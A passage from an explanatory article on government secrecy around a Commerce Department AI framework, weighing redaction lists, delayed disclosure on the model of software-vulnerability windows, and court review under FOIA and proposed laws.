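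METR already makes redaction statements about its reviews of Anthropic. The government had to do something similar when it refused Protect Democracy's request, listing each record and its reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny learned from that list that 28 of the 30 records identified trusted partners to AI companies, and that the government's only record on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order from May. These facts were more specific than much of what officials had volunteered about the framework.

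Delayed publication would suit cases that involve security flaws. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish it. The Commerce Department could have named its legal authority and the general type of danger on 12 June, explained on 30 June what Anthropic had changed, and released the evidence in the autumn. The department might still have had to withhold details that would help people attack other companies' models. Fixing the release date in advance would matter because officials who have made a mistake have a reason to keep judging the evidence too sensitive to release.

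Each option works better if someone independent can decide whether information should stay secret. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for emergency orders and let courts review them. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure and court review for any government restriction on an AI model, whichever law officials use. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can already read all seven pages of the unpublished framework in private and order the government to release whatever it has no legal ground to withhold.
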